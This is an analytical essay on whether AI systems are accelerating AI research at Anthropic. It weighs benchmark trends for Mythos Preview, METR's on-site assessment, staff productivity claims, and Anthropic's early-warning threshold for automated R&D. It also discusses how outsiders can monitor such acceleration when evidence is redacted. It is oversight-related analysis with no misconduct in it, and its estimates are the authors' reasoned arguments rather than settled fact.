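A short period also magnifies errors in the score. If the new model's true score were 2 points lower, the ratio of 3 would fall to 2.2, while the ratio of 1.7 would fall only to 1.4. Such errors are likely because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score especially uncertain. Another equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

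METR had similar trouble with its own tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the tests could measure. The problem remained in November, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

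A point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, so a doubled slope could also overstate or understate the acceleration. Mythos Preview was probably above the old trend, but the figures are too rough to show whether the pace of progress had doubled.

### Why a steeper line doesn't show its cause

Scores can rise faster because a company hires more people, buys more computers or finds a better training method. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic concluded that human researchers were responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview that it could identify. It said this was its most direct evidence and the hardest to publish. It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the slope of the scores could not measure what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.

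Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computers to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a much lower figure. Cotra, who works at METR, treats progress as a combination of better methods and more training computation. Suppose, for illustration, that methods account for 60% of normal progress and computation for 40%. To double the total without speeding up the growth in computation, methods would have to improve s times as fast, where

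0.6 × s + 0.4 = 2, so s = 2.67.

Cotra then assumes that research labour and computers for experiments matter about equally, which makes progress in methods proportional to the square root of labour. For methods to improve 2.67 times as fast, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast (2.67²). Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

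In this example, a fourfold gain in productivity would raise the overall pace to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6 times normal, which agrees with Anthropic's conclusion that it was below 2. But the 40-fold requirement holds only if progress in methods grows with something closer to the fourth root of labour. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting gains of about 12-fold. That would be enough to double the pace under Cotra's assumptions but far too little under Anthropic's from April, so even a perfectly accurate staff survey wouldn't establish whether the pace had doubled.

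### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access than earlier outside reviewers. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

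Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this might be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

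The data included models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. The evidence for some lasting acceleration is therefore stronger than it was in April, but one unusually good model could still account for part of the apparent doubling.

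METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is less than double.

The 80% figure is much harder to check than the 1.9 figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Cotra adds that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

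Outsiders have proposed other causes. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the scores of OpenAI's models also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's similar acceleration in late 2025 could have come from adopting the same training method later. This is a good explanation for how the acceleration began, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered at that time. It is less clear that one method could sustain the faster pace for a year, although OpenAI's faster trend also lasted.

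Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models didn't explain the rise. But companies also use computers to test ideas before training a full model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computers for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. By the same arithmetic as before, AI would then have directly raised the pace to less than 1.45 times the old one.

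Much of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the feedback loop. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, the computers arguably count. The distinction still matters to a regulator, because limits on computers for research would slow the loop more if Tadepalli is right.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In August 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold increase in pace from one of the private indicators. In its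 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects that pace and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra had already interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic was over the threshold.

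A forward-looking threshold makes sense when evidence arrives late, and it resembles Anthropic's precautionary decision to tighten its biology safeguards in 2025. But outsiders can't check an expectation based on private forecasts, whereas they can roughly compare an observed doubling with benchmark scores.

### What staff and models actually do

*When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it could be biased, but the rise is too large for small rating errors to explain.

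The share of research work done by AI does not measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI instantly did 26% of a fixed amount of work, people would finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the original time, so the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI instead did extra work that nobody would have had time for, its share could be high and the gain small, or the extra experiments could turn out to be the most valuable ones. Counting the code AI writes does not measure the speed-up either. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, the researcher would work at most twice as fast, however much code the AI wrote.

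Measures of judgement may be more useful, because choosing what to try next is a large part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a comparison of Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. However, the comparison covered isolated decisions, while a researcher also has to deal with the consequences of a choice for weeks.

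People can badly misjudge their own speed. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Benchmark results at the time had suggested that AI would help considerably. A conference page from AI Engineer uses METR's trial and tests of long tasks as an example of how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Unlike many benchmark tasks, the work in the trial was part of large projects with unwritten standards, and the programmers already knew the code well enough to work quickly alone.

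The result is now out of date because the models are far better. In METR's follow-up, discussed in its February 2026 progress report, programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. Many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR (2026) regarded the follow-up as weak evidence about the size of the gain. The original trial is still a good reason to doubt staff who say they are four or 12 times as productive.

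### Using a trend as an alarm

Anthropic argues that if general AI progress is not accelerating, AI is probably not accelerating it. This is mostly right, but AI could also be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. If human researchers were running out of easy ideas, AI might do a growing share of the work while the benchmark trend stayed steady. A steady trend is therefore good evidence that the pace of progress has not suddenly doubled, but weaker evidence that AI is contributing little.

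Benchmark trends are also slow to reveal an acceleration. If the pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, a new model would be only 2.5 points above the old trend after two months, a gap that the choice of benchmarks could easily explain. After six months, it would be 7.5 points above. METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold almost four months later.

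Even so, anyone can calculate a slope from public scores without a company's permission, and use it to decide when to ask for better evidence. That evidence would include how much computation went into experiments, how often staff had to correct the models' work, and how long it took to turn an idea into a measurable improvement. A company could also randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its newest model and teams with the previous one. Staff would be less likely to avoid such a trial than one that required them to work without AI, and the results would show what the new model added. An outside assessor would still need to see the records, because the details that best explain faster progress are the ones a company most wants to hide from competitors.
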